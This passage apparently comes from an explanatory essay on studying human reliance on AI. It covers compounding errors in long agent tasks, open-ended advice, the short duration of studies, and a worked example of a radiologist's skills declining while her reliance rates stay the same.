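Researchers could divide the work into steps and test a user's trust in each one, but a user whose trust in every step is perfectly calibrated could still expect far too much from the finished product. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all 50 without a mistake only 61% of the time. How well agents perform on very long tasks is also uncertain, because METR's measurements aren't yet reliable for them.

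Open-ended advice may have no right answer, so nobody can count how often a user was right to switch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own to different extents. This shows what attracts people to an adviser, but an adviser that shares someone's values may still serve them badly. Researchers can test the factual parts of open-ended advice. If a chatbot tells a tenant to confront her landlord and says she has 14 days to appeal, they can check the deadline and see whether she trusted that claim too much.

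The last difficulty is that these studies are short, but people use AI systems for months, while developers update them and users' own abilities change. Participants who watched videos of chatbots and cars finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average, and those in the hotel experiment judged 16 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects people's learning or skills in the longer term.

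Suppose Ines uses the tool for a year and gets out of practice. She can no longer read 10 of the 20 X-rays that she used to get right and the tool got wrong, so alone she would now be right on 40 of the 100 X-rays instead of 50. The tool hasn't changed, and neither have her two reliance rates. She still switches to its right answers 75% of the time and resists its wrong ones 40% of the time. But her final score has fallen from 68 to 64, and a hospital that monitored only the reliance rates would miss the decline.
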